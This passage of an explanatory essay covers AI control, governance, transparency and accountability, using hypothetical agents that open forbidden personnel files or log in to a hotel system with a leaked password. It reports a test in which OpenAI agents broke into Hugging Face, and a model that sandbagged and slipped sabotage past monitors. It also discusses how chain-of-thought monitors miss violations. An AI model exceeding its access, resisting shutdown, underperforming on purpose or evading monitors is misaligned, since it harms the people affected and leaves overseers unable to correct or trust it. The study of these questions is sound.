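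Tracking looks a lot like alignment, with the moral reasons of designers and commanders as the target, and tracing requires a person whom others could later hold to account. So meaningful human control already includes a good part of both alignment and accountability. But it may leave out control in the plain sense of being able to stop the system. A drone that nobody could recall after launch might still satisfy both conditions, because it responded to the right reasons and a well-informed officer answered for it.

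### Loss of control as an official risk

Governments increasingly write about control in terms of its loss. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, point out that California's Senate Bill 53, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the EU's code of practice all address loss of control and place obligations on developers. How officials define loss of control determines what developers have to prepare for.

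The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed it, loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must give particular attention. The others include cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The code defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible sources it lists include misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

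China's government drafted its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, dated September 2025, with research organisations and companies. Its stated aim is a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem (Science and Technology Daily, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, 2025). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the framework's practical demands, which include final authority for humans, circuit breakers and one-click control. China Daily (2025) reported the drafters' warning that nobody can rule out future AI becoming self-aware and trying to break free of human control. It also quoted Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who saw a "major leap" from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

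The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) defines loss of control more narrowly than the EU code does, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way for people to regain it.

Suppose an agent ignores its shutdown command for an afternoon, until engineers cut the power to the building. That would seem to meet the EU code's definition of loss of control, because people could no longer reliably shut the system down, but not Bengio and colleagues' definition, because the engineers regained control. Someone working from the Chinese framework would ask why the circuit breaker failed, and perhaps whether the agent was trying to get free.

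The word "anyone" also matters. If a criminal steals a model and it does whatever he asks, the developer has lost control of it, but the system is still under someone's control. The EU code refers to humans in general, which leaves this case unclear. ASIS International, a security industry association, quotes an even looser phrase from the Commission's press release, "loss of control over the model", which could easily cover the theft.

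Stix and colleagues respond to this variety by grading loss of control by its severity and duration. They also allow that either misalignment or malfunction can trigger it. If they are right about the triggers, alignment alone cannot prevent loss of control, because a system with good aims can still malfunction.

Other official and academic texts link the two words more closely. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which suggests that control problems come from misalignment. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) uses "Control" as the name of a risk category that covers misalignment, loss of control and rogue AI. Under that classification, the travel agent's search would be a control failure even if the company could have switched the agent off at any moment. The classification seems to have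 little benefit, since it obscures whether the company could still stop the agent, which is what an engineer would most want to know.

These definitions do not easily cover a possibility that Russell raises. People might hand the management of their civilisation to obedient machines and slowly lose the skill and energy to take it back. No machine would have resisted, and the off switches would still work, but nobody would dare to use them.

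### Whether the systems work well enough to escape

People who fear losing control of AI systems assume that the systems are competent, and some researchers think this concedes far too much. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which organisations deployed AI systems that did not work. It argues that people who worry about runaway systems and badly chosen objectives presume that the industry can make a system carry out whatever objective it is given. How to restrain a superhuman optimiser is irrelevant to somebody who loses a benefit payment because a fraud-detection program cannot detect fraud, and talk of such optimisers may help vendors to sell the program.

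This objection was strong in 2022 and remains strong against many of the systems it was about, but it is now much harder to sustain as a general reply to worries about control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which software that doesn't work could hardly have done. So some systems are now competent enough to take serious actions that nobody asked for. The break-in is no evidence that a welfare agency's fraud detector works, and it falls well short of showing that a system could escape for good.

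A system can also be competent and still malfunction, which both sides of this dispute sometimes overlook. The travel agent did damage because it was bad at applying a company policy but good at finding a passport number, whereas a less able agent would have given up at the airline's form.

Raji and colleagues' point also applies to the means of control. Monitors, access limits and stop buttons are largely software, and companies sell them as confidently as their other products. A legislator who requires a stop button has good reason to ask whether anybody has shown that it works, as Raji and colleagues would ask of any AI product.

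## What governance means, inside companies and between states

AI governance is informally defined as all the non-technical work needed to address AI risk. This definition is handy, but it leaves out who governs and who has to comply, which are quite different for a company's compliance office and a treaty. It also excludes the part of the field that is technical.

### Who governs whom

As a research field, governance deals with whole societies. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, defined the problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions so that advanced AI does as much good as possible. In its motivating scenario, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push could bring superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion or cyber-operations within 6 to 24 months. AI safety researchers would ask how to build such a system safely, while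 governance researchers would ask about the people building it, including whether they have enough time, the right incentives and an organisation that supports caution. Governance in this sense covers everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, and the field is still trying to answer who would govern them.

Dafoe's slides for a later talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), define governance in two ways. Descriptively, it is the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. Normatively, it is a good set of such processes, usually meaning ones that are effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. An industry in which every company does as it likes has governance only in the descriptive sense. Dafoe's handbook chapter *AI Governance* (2022) keeps both definitions and adds that governance involves much more than the acts of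 governments.

Inside an organisation, senior managers govern their staff and, through contracts, their suppliers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary guide to doing this, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). One part of it, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists what organisations should achieve under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping identifies the risks in a particular setting, measuring includes testing, and managing means responding to the results. The govern function applies throughout the other three. It covers policies, staff training and the assignment of roles, and it requires executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk.

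The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar purpose. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, describes an AI management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for responsible AI, along with the processes for achieving them. The standard suits organisations of any size that provide or use products containing AI, according to IEC (2023), the electrical standards body that publishes it jointly with ISO. It would therefore suit the company with the travel agent, although that company trained no model. If the company had followed either document, someone would probably have been responsible for noticing that the policy on personnel files had no matching permission setting.

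Frontier developers' own safety frameworks also belong in this category. The weakness of internal governance is that the organisation sets much of its own standard. NIST asks a company to show that the remaining danger from a system does not exceed the company's "risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates a lot of risk could still follow the framework faithfully.

Through public regulation, the state governs companies and can punish those that don't comply. The EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight are an example. Companies don't have to follow a government agency's advice, even when it covers the same subjects as regulation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices from NIST and two US security agencies for handling incidents during training and testing in which AI agents undermine their operators' safeguards without being instructed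 to. One practice is to notify the government, but all ten are voluntary, so a developer that kept such an incident quiet would be ignoring advice.

Politicians also govern the people who write the advice. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. A revision is under way, and the 2023 version's category on workforce diversity is an obvious candidate for removal.

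Agreements between states usually have no higher authority to enforce them. Dafoe considers military competition between great powers one of the hardest things to govern. A state that fears falling behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Arms control is also difficult because AI's peaceful uses are often hard to separate from its military ones. He thinks strong global institutions may ultimately be necessary, and that building them would be an unprecedented challenge.

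*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) uses "technical AI governance" to mean technical analysis and tools that support effective governance, rather than governing itself. This work can help officials see that they need to act, for example by tracking how convincing AI-generated video has become, and it can help them compare possible rules. It can also make rules enforceable. Many governments like the idea of watermarks, hidden signals in AI output that a detector program can find. But Reuel and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods achieve what policymakers want from them, so a law requiring watermarks could fail for technical reasons alone.

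Reuel and colleagues exclude technical work that only makes AI systems safer, and say that solving every problem on their list would not solve governance. Some of the tools could also do harm. For example, hardware that lets officials monitor the training of very large models might also let them spy on people who use the same chips legitimately.

### Liability or reliability

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that ethics papers treat governance primarily as a way to assign liability and maintain accountability, while safety papers focus more on keeping systems robust and reliable throughout their life. In the travel case, an ethics researcher would want rules that settle who owes the forty colleagues an explanation or compensation, and a safety researcher would want rules that keep the agent within its permissions, including after the developer's next update.

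The same difference appears in research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Ethics papers discuss who is liable for what happens after a model is released, while safety papers mostly study misuse. But both communities see weak global coordination as a risk.

This contrast is probably too simple. Among the papers that try to join the two fields' concerns, 13 of the 38 from the safety side discussed informed public oversight with enforceable authority, compared with one of the 21 from the ethics side. Auditing and incident reporting concern accountability as much as robustness, and here the safety papers raised them. The numbers are small, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that nobody independently checked how they sorted the papers by theme or type of risk.

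### Choosing values and instilling them

A common division of labour makes engineers responsible for getting an AI system to follow the values it is given, and leaves the choice of those values to governance. This is appealing because engineers have no special authority to decide how other people should live, and few legislators know how to train a model. It also fits Gabriel and Keeling's proposal that a fair process should decide what AI is aligned with.

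The informal essay that split the alignment problem into six parts argues against this arrangement. It grants that a fully general way of giving machines goals might exist, perhaps by reading the goals from people's brains. But it finds it equally plausible that different values need different methods, so that a value that is easy to instil with one training method is very hard to instil with another. Engineers who choose a method would then rule out some values, possibly before any institution had discussed them. Early AI systems may also change the economy and the public opinion that surround people's choice of values for later systems.

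The travel agent shows how a method could limit the choice. Suppose the developer trains the agent with human feedback, as OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and the raters see each booking's fare and arrival time but not the folders the agent opened on the way. Their ratings can teach the agent to find good flights but not to respect colleagues' privacy. If the staff then voted for privacy, this method could not deliver it. Averaging the ratings would cause a similar difficulty. An average can reflect what most employees like, but a rule that any employee may keep her own file closed is hard to recover from it, because the rule gives each employee a veto.

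The best reply is that engineers can train a model to follow written rules in general, instead of instilling each value separately. An institution can then change the values by changing the rules. The staff's decision about privacy becomes a sentence in the rules. If raters need to know about the folders, the developer can show them the agent's full log. On this view, the method restricts the choice only when people can't put a value into words, or can't tell from the record whether the agent complied.

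That seems largely right for a rule about files. It is less convincing for dignity or fairness, because a rule requiring an agent to treat people fairly leaves most of the decision to whoever interprets it, and here the model does part of the interpreting. Following written rules is also itself a value, and a society that wanted machines to refuse some lawful orders would need a model with different training. So governance and engineering can divide the work, but they can't finish it in a single handover. Those who set the rules need to know what training can achieve before they choose, and they may have to choose again after engineers test the model.

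Research on this boundary is also where the safety and ethics communities meet most directly, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. Papers that join the two fields apply safety methods, such as learning from human ratings, to the question of whose values a system should have. In more hostile papers, researchers doubt that anyone can combine contested values into one target.

### Whether governance is a problem like alignment

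Dafoe offers the best case for treating them as problems of the same kind. He compares controlling AI with the old political problem of aligning and controlling powerful bodies such as corporations, armies and political parties. People have only patchwork solutions to the political problem, and these sometimes fail catastrophically, as in a military coup. He expects the two problems to become entangled as AI makes some of these bodies more powerful.

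A regulator who gives a company a target is much like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, because the company may meet the target in a way that defeats its purpose. But a company can also sue the regulator or lobby for a different law, and its employees can leak documents. More importantly, people judge governance partly by its legitimacy, including whether the governed have good reason to accept it, whereas nobody asks whether the travel agent accepts the company's authority. Agreements between states fit the comparison even less well, because neither state is the other's principal.

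One can instead see governance as the means of dealing with the other four problems. NIST comes close to this in describing "govern" as the function that enables the rest. Dafoe went much further in 2018, calling the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing adequately with extreme risks. "Sufficient" looks too strong if nobody knows how to build a safe system, since even an excellent regulator could then only forbid unsafe ones. A defender could rightly answer that a ban would also remove the danger, but it would leave alignment unsolved.

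Definitions can make this view look stronger than it is. If governance means good governance, and good governance is effective, then governance helps with the other problems by definition. Reuel and colleagues count the means of holding people accountable as part of governance, so in their usage any improvement in accountability also improves governance. The descriptive definition avoids this problem, because rules and institutions can exist without achieving anything.

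On that definition, governance is mostly a means to the other four, but it also has its own problem of who may decide for everybody else. Perfect alignment would not solve that problem, because an agent that followed its instructions exactly would still need somebody with the authority to give them.

### A required test before release

Suppose a law barred developers from releasing an office agent until an independent tester had shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent opens a forbidden file in fewer than one task in 1,000. NIST already recommends that organisations test AI systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, but this law would be compulsory, and the legislature rather than the company would decide how much risk is tolerable.

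Suppose an agent opens a forbidden file with probability *p* in each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 1,000, that chance falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches about 3,000. The agent therefore has to complete about 3,000 test tasks without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. An agent with a rate just under that limit would still open nearly 1,000 forbidden files in a million tasks. Whether that is acceptable is a political question that testing cannot settle.

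The law depends on alignment research in two ways. First, somebody has to turn "forbidden" into a definite target, which Reuel and colleagues call operationalization. This is difficult because the company's policy may forbid different files from those the employees would want closed. Second, developers need training methods that produce an agent able to pass, since without them the law amounts to a ban.

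The calculation assumes that the agent behaves in the office as it did in the test. NIST recommends measuring performance under conditions similar to actual use, so the test should include an unlocked folder with a passport number in it. Bostrom's warning that a machine might hide its goals during tests also applies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that both communities doubt what evaluations can establish, and they quote an ethics paper's complaint that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure.

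Control matters before and after release. The tester has to contain the agent while testing it because it might otherwise break into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face during one test. If failures appear after release, the developer has to be able to withdraw the agent. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so it has to rely almost entirely on testing to find failures before release.

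The law also has to hold developers accountable, because they could otherwise skip the test or pay for a lenient one. NIST wants executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk, but its framework is voluntary, so no outsider can force them to. The legislature also has to decide whether passing the test is a defence. If it is, and the agent later reads the forty personnel files, the colleagues may have no legal claim against the developer.

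Finally, the tester needs information. Reuel and colleagues distinguish access, which here means being able to run the agent and read its logs, from verification, which would include checking that the version on sale is the one that passed. They warn that broad access can conflict with security, since every outsider with access to the model's internals is another possible route for theft. The tester may need that access anyway, whereas a customer may need only the test result, and the forty colleagues would want to know which files the agent opened. A law that only required developers to be transparent would leave unclear which information each of these people should get.

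## What transparency means, and transparency to whom

Transparency means giving someone information about something for a purpose, so nobody can judge whether a system is transparent without saying to whom and for what. The same document can help one audience and harm another. The IT department can use the full log of the travel agent's search to find the folder that somebody should have locked. If the company sent that log to all forty colleagues, each would learn what the agent had read about the others, though they needed only the lines about themselves.

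### Five kinds and their audiences

Interpretability mainly serves developers. They study a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to find faults that its answers don't show. One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to detect a single fact from the activations, such as whether the model is about to produce something unsafe.

An explanation of a decision is for the person it affects. Someone refused a loan wants to know why, whether the lender had its facts right, and what she could change. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to such an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation, in this case the lender, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, though it may know very little about how the system works.

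Documentation is for people who build on a model or buy it. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet answers standard questions about why the data was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, do the same for trained models. They report performance separately for different groups, so that a buyer can see, for example, whether a face-recognition program makes more mistakes on people with darker skin. Frontier developers now publish longer "system cards". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a public change log, which records that the company misconfigured a health evaluation and corrected the results. But the card's account of the training data mentions only diverse datasets and filtering, so a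 novelist could not tell from it whether OpenAI used her books.

Developers also disclose information to regulators and the public, such as safety plans, test results and incident reports. This information is as much about the company as about the model.

Finally, some models write out their reasoning as they work, and a monitor can read it in time to intervene. The monitor may be a person, but it is often another model.

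### Interpretability and explanation

Roytburg and Miller describe interpretability in safety research as auditing models' opaque mechanisms, and transparency in ethics research as making automated decisions interpretable to the people they affect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also count transparency among the concerns that safety and ethics researchers share. The two kinds of work share methods, and one of the simplest is to change something and see whether the result changes.

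Suppose a lender's program takes an applicant's income, subtracts twice her debts, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of £34,000 and debts of £9,000 scores 34 − 18 = 16, and the lender turns her down. With £2,000 less debt, she would have scored 20 and got the loan. If she really owes only £6,000, she can also tell from this explanation that the lender's mistake is why she was turned down, since her correct score is 22. Anyone who can run the program again with different figures can find this out without looking inside it.

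Interpretability researchers do something similar inside a model. They can copy some activations from the model's run on one application into its run on another. If the decision flips, those activations probably affect it.

The users need different things, though, so progress in transparency for one may not help another. The applicant needs one decision explained in terms she can check and dispute, and a map of the activations would be useless to her. The developer needs to know what the model does across many thousands of applications, for instance whether it infers ethnicity from postcodes, and can learn very little of this from the £2,000 figure she was given. A true explanation can also mislead her. A lender whose program counted postcodes as well could honestly tell her to pay off £2,000 and never mention where she lives. Better interpretability might expose the use of postcodes, but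 it would not make the lender tell her about it.

### What the law makes developers disclose

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Each of them must publish a report with every new model, describing such things as its intended uses and the restrictions on it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties:

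- They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it.
- Their reports on new models must summarise their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

Every developer the law covers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public learns less than the office does, because companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and California's public records law does not apply to the incident reports. A large developer that breaks these rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

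"Catastrophic" here means, roughly, that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Neither the travel agent's search nor a lender's refusal of a loan comes close to that.

The EU AI Act requires disclosure to more audiences. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators who ask for it, tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the content they trained it on. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless the Act classes their model as a systemic risk. All providers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under other rules, providers of high-risk systems must supply usable instructions, and people must be told when they are dealing with a machine. Of the disclosures required by either law, the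 training summary comes closest to answering the novelist, though it need not list individual books.

Both laws depend heavily on what companies report about themselves, which is partly why people also call for audits. What outsiders learn also depends on employees. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI fired three safety employees around the start of October 2026. Two of them said the company had objected to their communication with outside safety organisations. One had worked with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information and were not fired for raising safety concerns. Understanding AI points out that the remaining employees cannot tell which account is right, and some may soon have to decide whether to raise concerns themselves.

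### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have measured what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power and labour, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Each indicator has a definition and an example of a disclosure that would satisfy it. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six that did not. They used an AI agent to help with the search and checked everything it found.

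| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effect. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a good result reflects ability or memorization.

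The fall of 17 points is hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet, so a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points. The set of companies also changed, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly urges caution, but some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

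It is also too early to use the index to judge the new laws. When the 2025 edition appeared, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only four months and California's law was not yet in force. Companies that signed the EU code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies, but those that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences in score mainly to how much each company prioritises transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. If that is right, a legal duty could make the lowest-scoring companies much more transparent.

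The index measures transparency to the public, and does so well. None of its 100 indicators covers whether people who were refused a loan can find out why, so a company could score 100 without telling them.

### Reasoning that a monitor can read

Many recent models write a "chain of thought", in which they work through a problem before they answer or act. A monitor reads this text, usually along with a record of the model's actions, and flags signs of trouble. Suppose the travel agent had written that company policy barred access to the personnel folder, but that the folder was open and the airline needed a number. A monitor could then have stopped the agent before it opened any files. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this method alongside existing safety measures. They warned that it would miss some misbehaviour, and that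 developers' design decisions might remove the opportunity to use it.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean the degree to which people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. For the chain of thought, the researchers measured two rough proxies, which were how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Both abilities could make monitoring harder, because a model could leave its reasoning out of the chain of thought or, if it knows that people read it, change what it writes there.

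In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported good news about the second proxy. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text. It also stressed that these findings came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring.

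OpenAI still reads the chain of thought. It treats alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional one, and it has extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. Inside the company, it monitors the model's reasoning and full records of its actions, and Astra-class models have to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. It also wants ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

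OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra has also become better at avoiding flags, this result gives weaker support for relying on its alignment. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If OpenAI is right that Astra is both more aligned and less transparent than the model before it, that counts against the strong form of the one-problem claim.

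A chain of thought that a monitor can read may be a poor guide to what influenced the model. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since shown that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed Anthropic's kind of test counted as faithful by other measures, so the problem is probably smaller than the low percentages suggest.

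Exame also reports a stranger result from a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored records of GPT-6 Astra's work. It missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. A plausible justification may have misled the monitor, but OpenAI has not explained the difference or given the number of records. Other published tests found the opposite, with the chain of thought helping a monitor catch problems it missed from actions alone. Transparency to an outside evaluator can also differ from transparency to the developer's own staff. OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

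Monitorability may well get worse. OpenAI's November study found that better basic training and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. The company expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Astra already uses a "looped" design, which runs its calculations through the same layers several times so that it does more reasoning for each word it writes. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might take the technique further until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

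Training may be able to reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model for writing a chain of thought that is informative about its own output. The measure is mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, and H is the uncertainty about the output before and after reading the chain. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, a chain that settles which it will be carries one bit of information, and a chain of pleasantries carries none. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to please one. Monitorability improved in all three of the models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the method would work on a frontier model that has become opaque for other reasons.

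### Seeing, understanding and governing

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue against the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and be able to govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which apply directly to AI. Disclosure achieves little if nobody who receives it has the power to act. It can expose people who would be safer unseen, and a company can hide what matters in thousands of pages. It can also leave inspection to individuals, such as loan applicants, who lack the time and training. Systems change, so a document written last month may not describe the current program. Even experts with complete access may not understand what they see.

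Ananny and Crawford treat an algorithmic system as an arrangement of people, institutions and machines, and want people to look across all of it as well as inside the code. They do not conclude that companies should keep more secrets. In the travel case, people would look at the vendor's setup guide and at whoever wrote a policy without locking the folder, neither of which they would find in the model's weights.

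Defenders of disclosure can accept all this and reply that people still cannot understand or govern what they cannot see. A regulator who never hears of an incident won't investigate it. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make the related claim that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability.

The reply is right that governing requires some information, but that doesn't mean people must see inside the machine. A court can make a company pay for damage without knowing how its model works, if someone can show the damage and trace it to the company. A required test before release only has to measure the model's behaviour. The reply is much stronger on understanding, because researchers who want to explain a mechanism need access to it.

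### Public weights and unexplained behaviour

Suppose a lender downloads a model with public weights and uses it to sort loan applications. Anyone can inspect all of its weights, but nobody can explain why it turns down some applicants and accepts others who look much the same.

| Who wants information | What the public weights give them |
|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | Complete access to the activations, but no explanation yet |
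| The applicant | Nothing she can use unless the lender reruns her application with different figures |
| The lender, as the model's user | A model it can test for itself, without a record of the training data |
| Regulators and the public | The model, but not the developer's risk assessments or incidents |
| A monitor | The model's written reasoning, if it produces any and the lender records it |

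Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek 32 points for transparency and Alibaba 26, although both publish their models' weights. Developers with open weights still scored higher on average than the others, so openness seems to go with transparency but doesn't guarantee it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium did publish its model's weights, data and training code.

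Even that degree of openness would not explain the lender's refusals. This supports Ananny and Crawford, because there is hardly anything left to disclose about such a model and people still don't understand it. But it also supports the defenders of disclosure, because outside researchers who have a model's weights can at least try to explain it and can check one another's results. With a closed model, they depend on whatever access the developer allows.

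The applicant needs the lender to check its figures, rerun her application and give her a reason she can dispute. She doesn't need a full explanation of the model. If the lender can't do these things reliably, a regulator could ban the lender's use of the model for loans without having to understand the model.

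## What accountability means, and who answers for an AI system's actions

An applicant may learn why a lender turned her down, but the lender can still ignore her complaint. To hold the lender to account, she needs somebody who can make it answer for its decision, such as a court or an ombudsman.

### An actor and a forum

The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they possessed. The relationship has since almost reversed, and people now use the word mainly for authorities' duty to answer to citizens. They also use it for almost anything good about an organisation, which is why Bovens compares the concept to a "dustbin filled with good intentions".

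His own definition is narrow. Accountability is a relationship between an actor, whose conduct is in question, and a forum, which judges that conduct. The forum might be a court, a parliament, a manager or a journalist. For the relationship to count as accountability:

- the actor must have a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, and general publicity does not count
- the forum must be able to ask questions
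- the forum must be able to pass judgement, which may be favourable
- the actor must face possible consequences, such as a fine or a ruined reputation

Bovens includes consequences in his definition of accountability because an actor with nothing to fear or gain is only supplying information. Some scholars would leave them out and say that explanation and debate are enough. For Bovens, the consequences only have to be possible, so a minister whom parliament questions and then clears has still been held accountable. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

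The forum may be the actor's principal, as parliament is when it delegates authority to a minister, but often it is not. A court, for example, has delegated nothing to the people it judges. So the forty colleagues whose files the travel agent read could be owed an account even though they delegated nothing to the agent.

In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A company that calls itself accountable is usually claiming the virtue. The mechanism concerns whether anybody can question or fine the company.

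### Reports, audits and lawsuits

Suppose the travel agent's next task is to book a room at a full hotel. It finds a password that a former receptionist posted online, logs in to the hotel's booking system and cancels a week of other people's reservations. The hotel loses £20,000. Its owner has never dealt with the agent's developer or the company that uses it.

If reporting is voluntary, the developer has no duty to explain the incident, even if it chooses to publish a frank account. There is also no definite forum unless a journalist starts asking questions. Bad publicity is a possible consequence, but only for developers that report. Bovens accepts that an actor can impose a duty on itself, so a developer that had publicly promised to report every break-in would be somewhat more accountable than one that had promised nothing.

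A compulsory audit provides both a duty and a forum. The auditor asks questions and passes judgement but usually cannot punish anyone, so there are no consequences unless a regulator or a customer acts on the findings. The audit may also examine something other than the hotel, such as whether the developer followed its own safety procedures.

Under a liability law, the owner can sue, and a court can then question the developer, judge it and order it to pay. The explanation is the part of accountability most likely to be missing, because the developer can settle the claim without giving one. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws this distinction between accountable parties, who step forward to answer, and liable parties, who step forward to compensate. The owner also has to find out whose agent logged in before she can sue anyone.

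### Four barriers to blame

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. She later worked with Cooper and others to update them for machine learning.

The barrier of "many hands" is that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say whose fault a failure is. In the hotel case, one company trained the model, another may have written the browsing tool, and the employer connected both to its accounts. Developers now often build on models that many other people helped make. Cooper and colleagues still think that tracing a harm to its source is a solvable technical problem. They suggest auditing each stage of development to find where a harm began.

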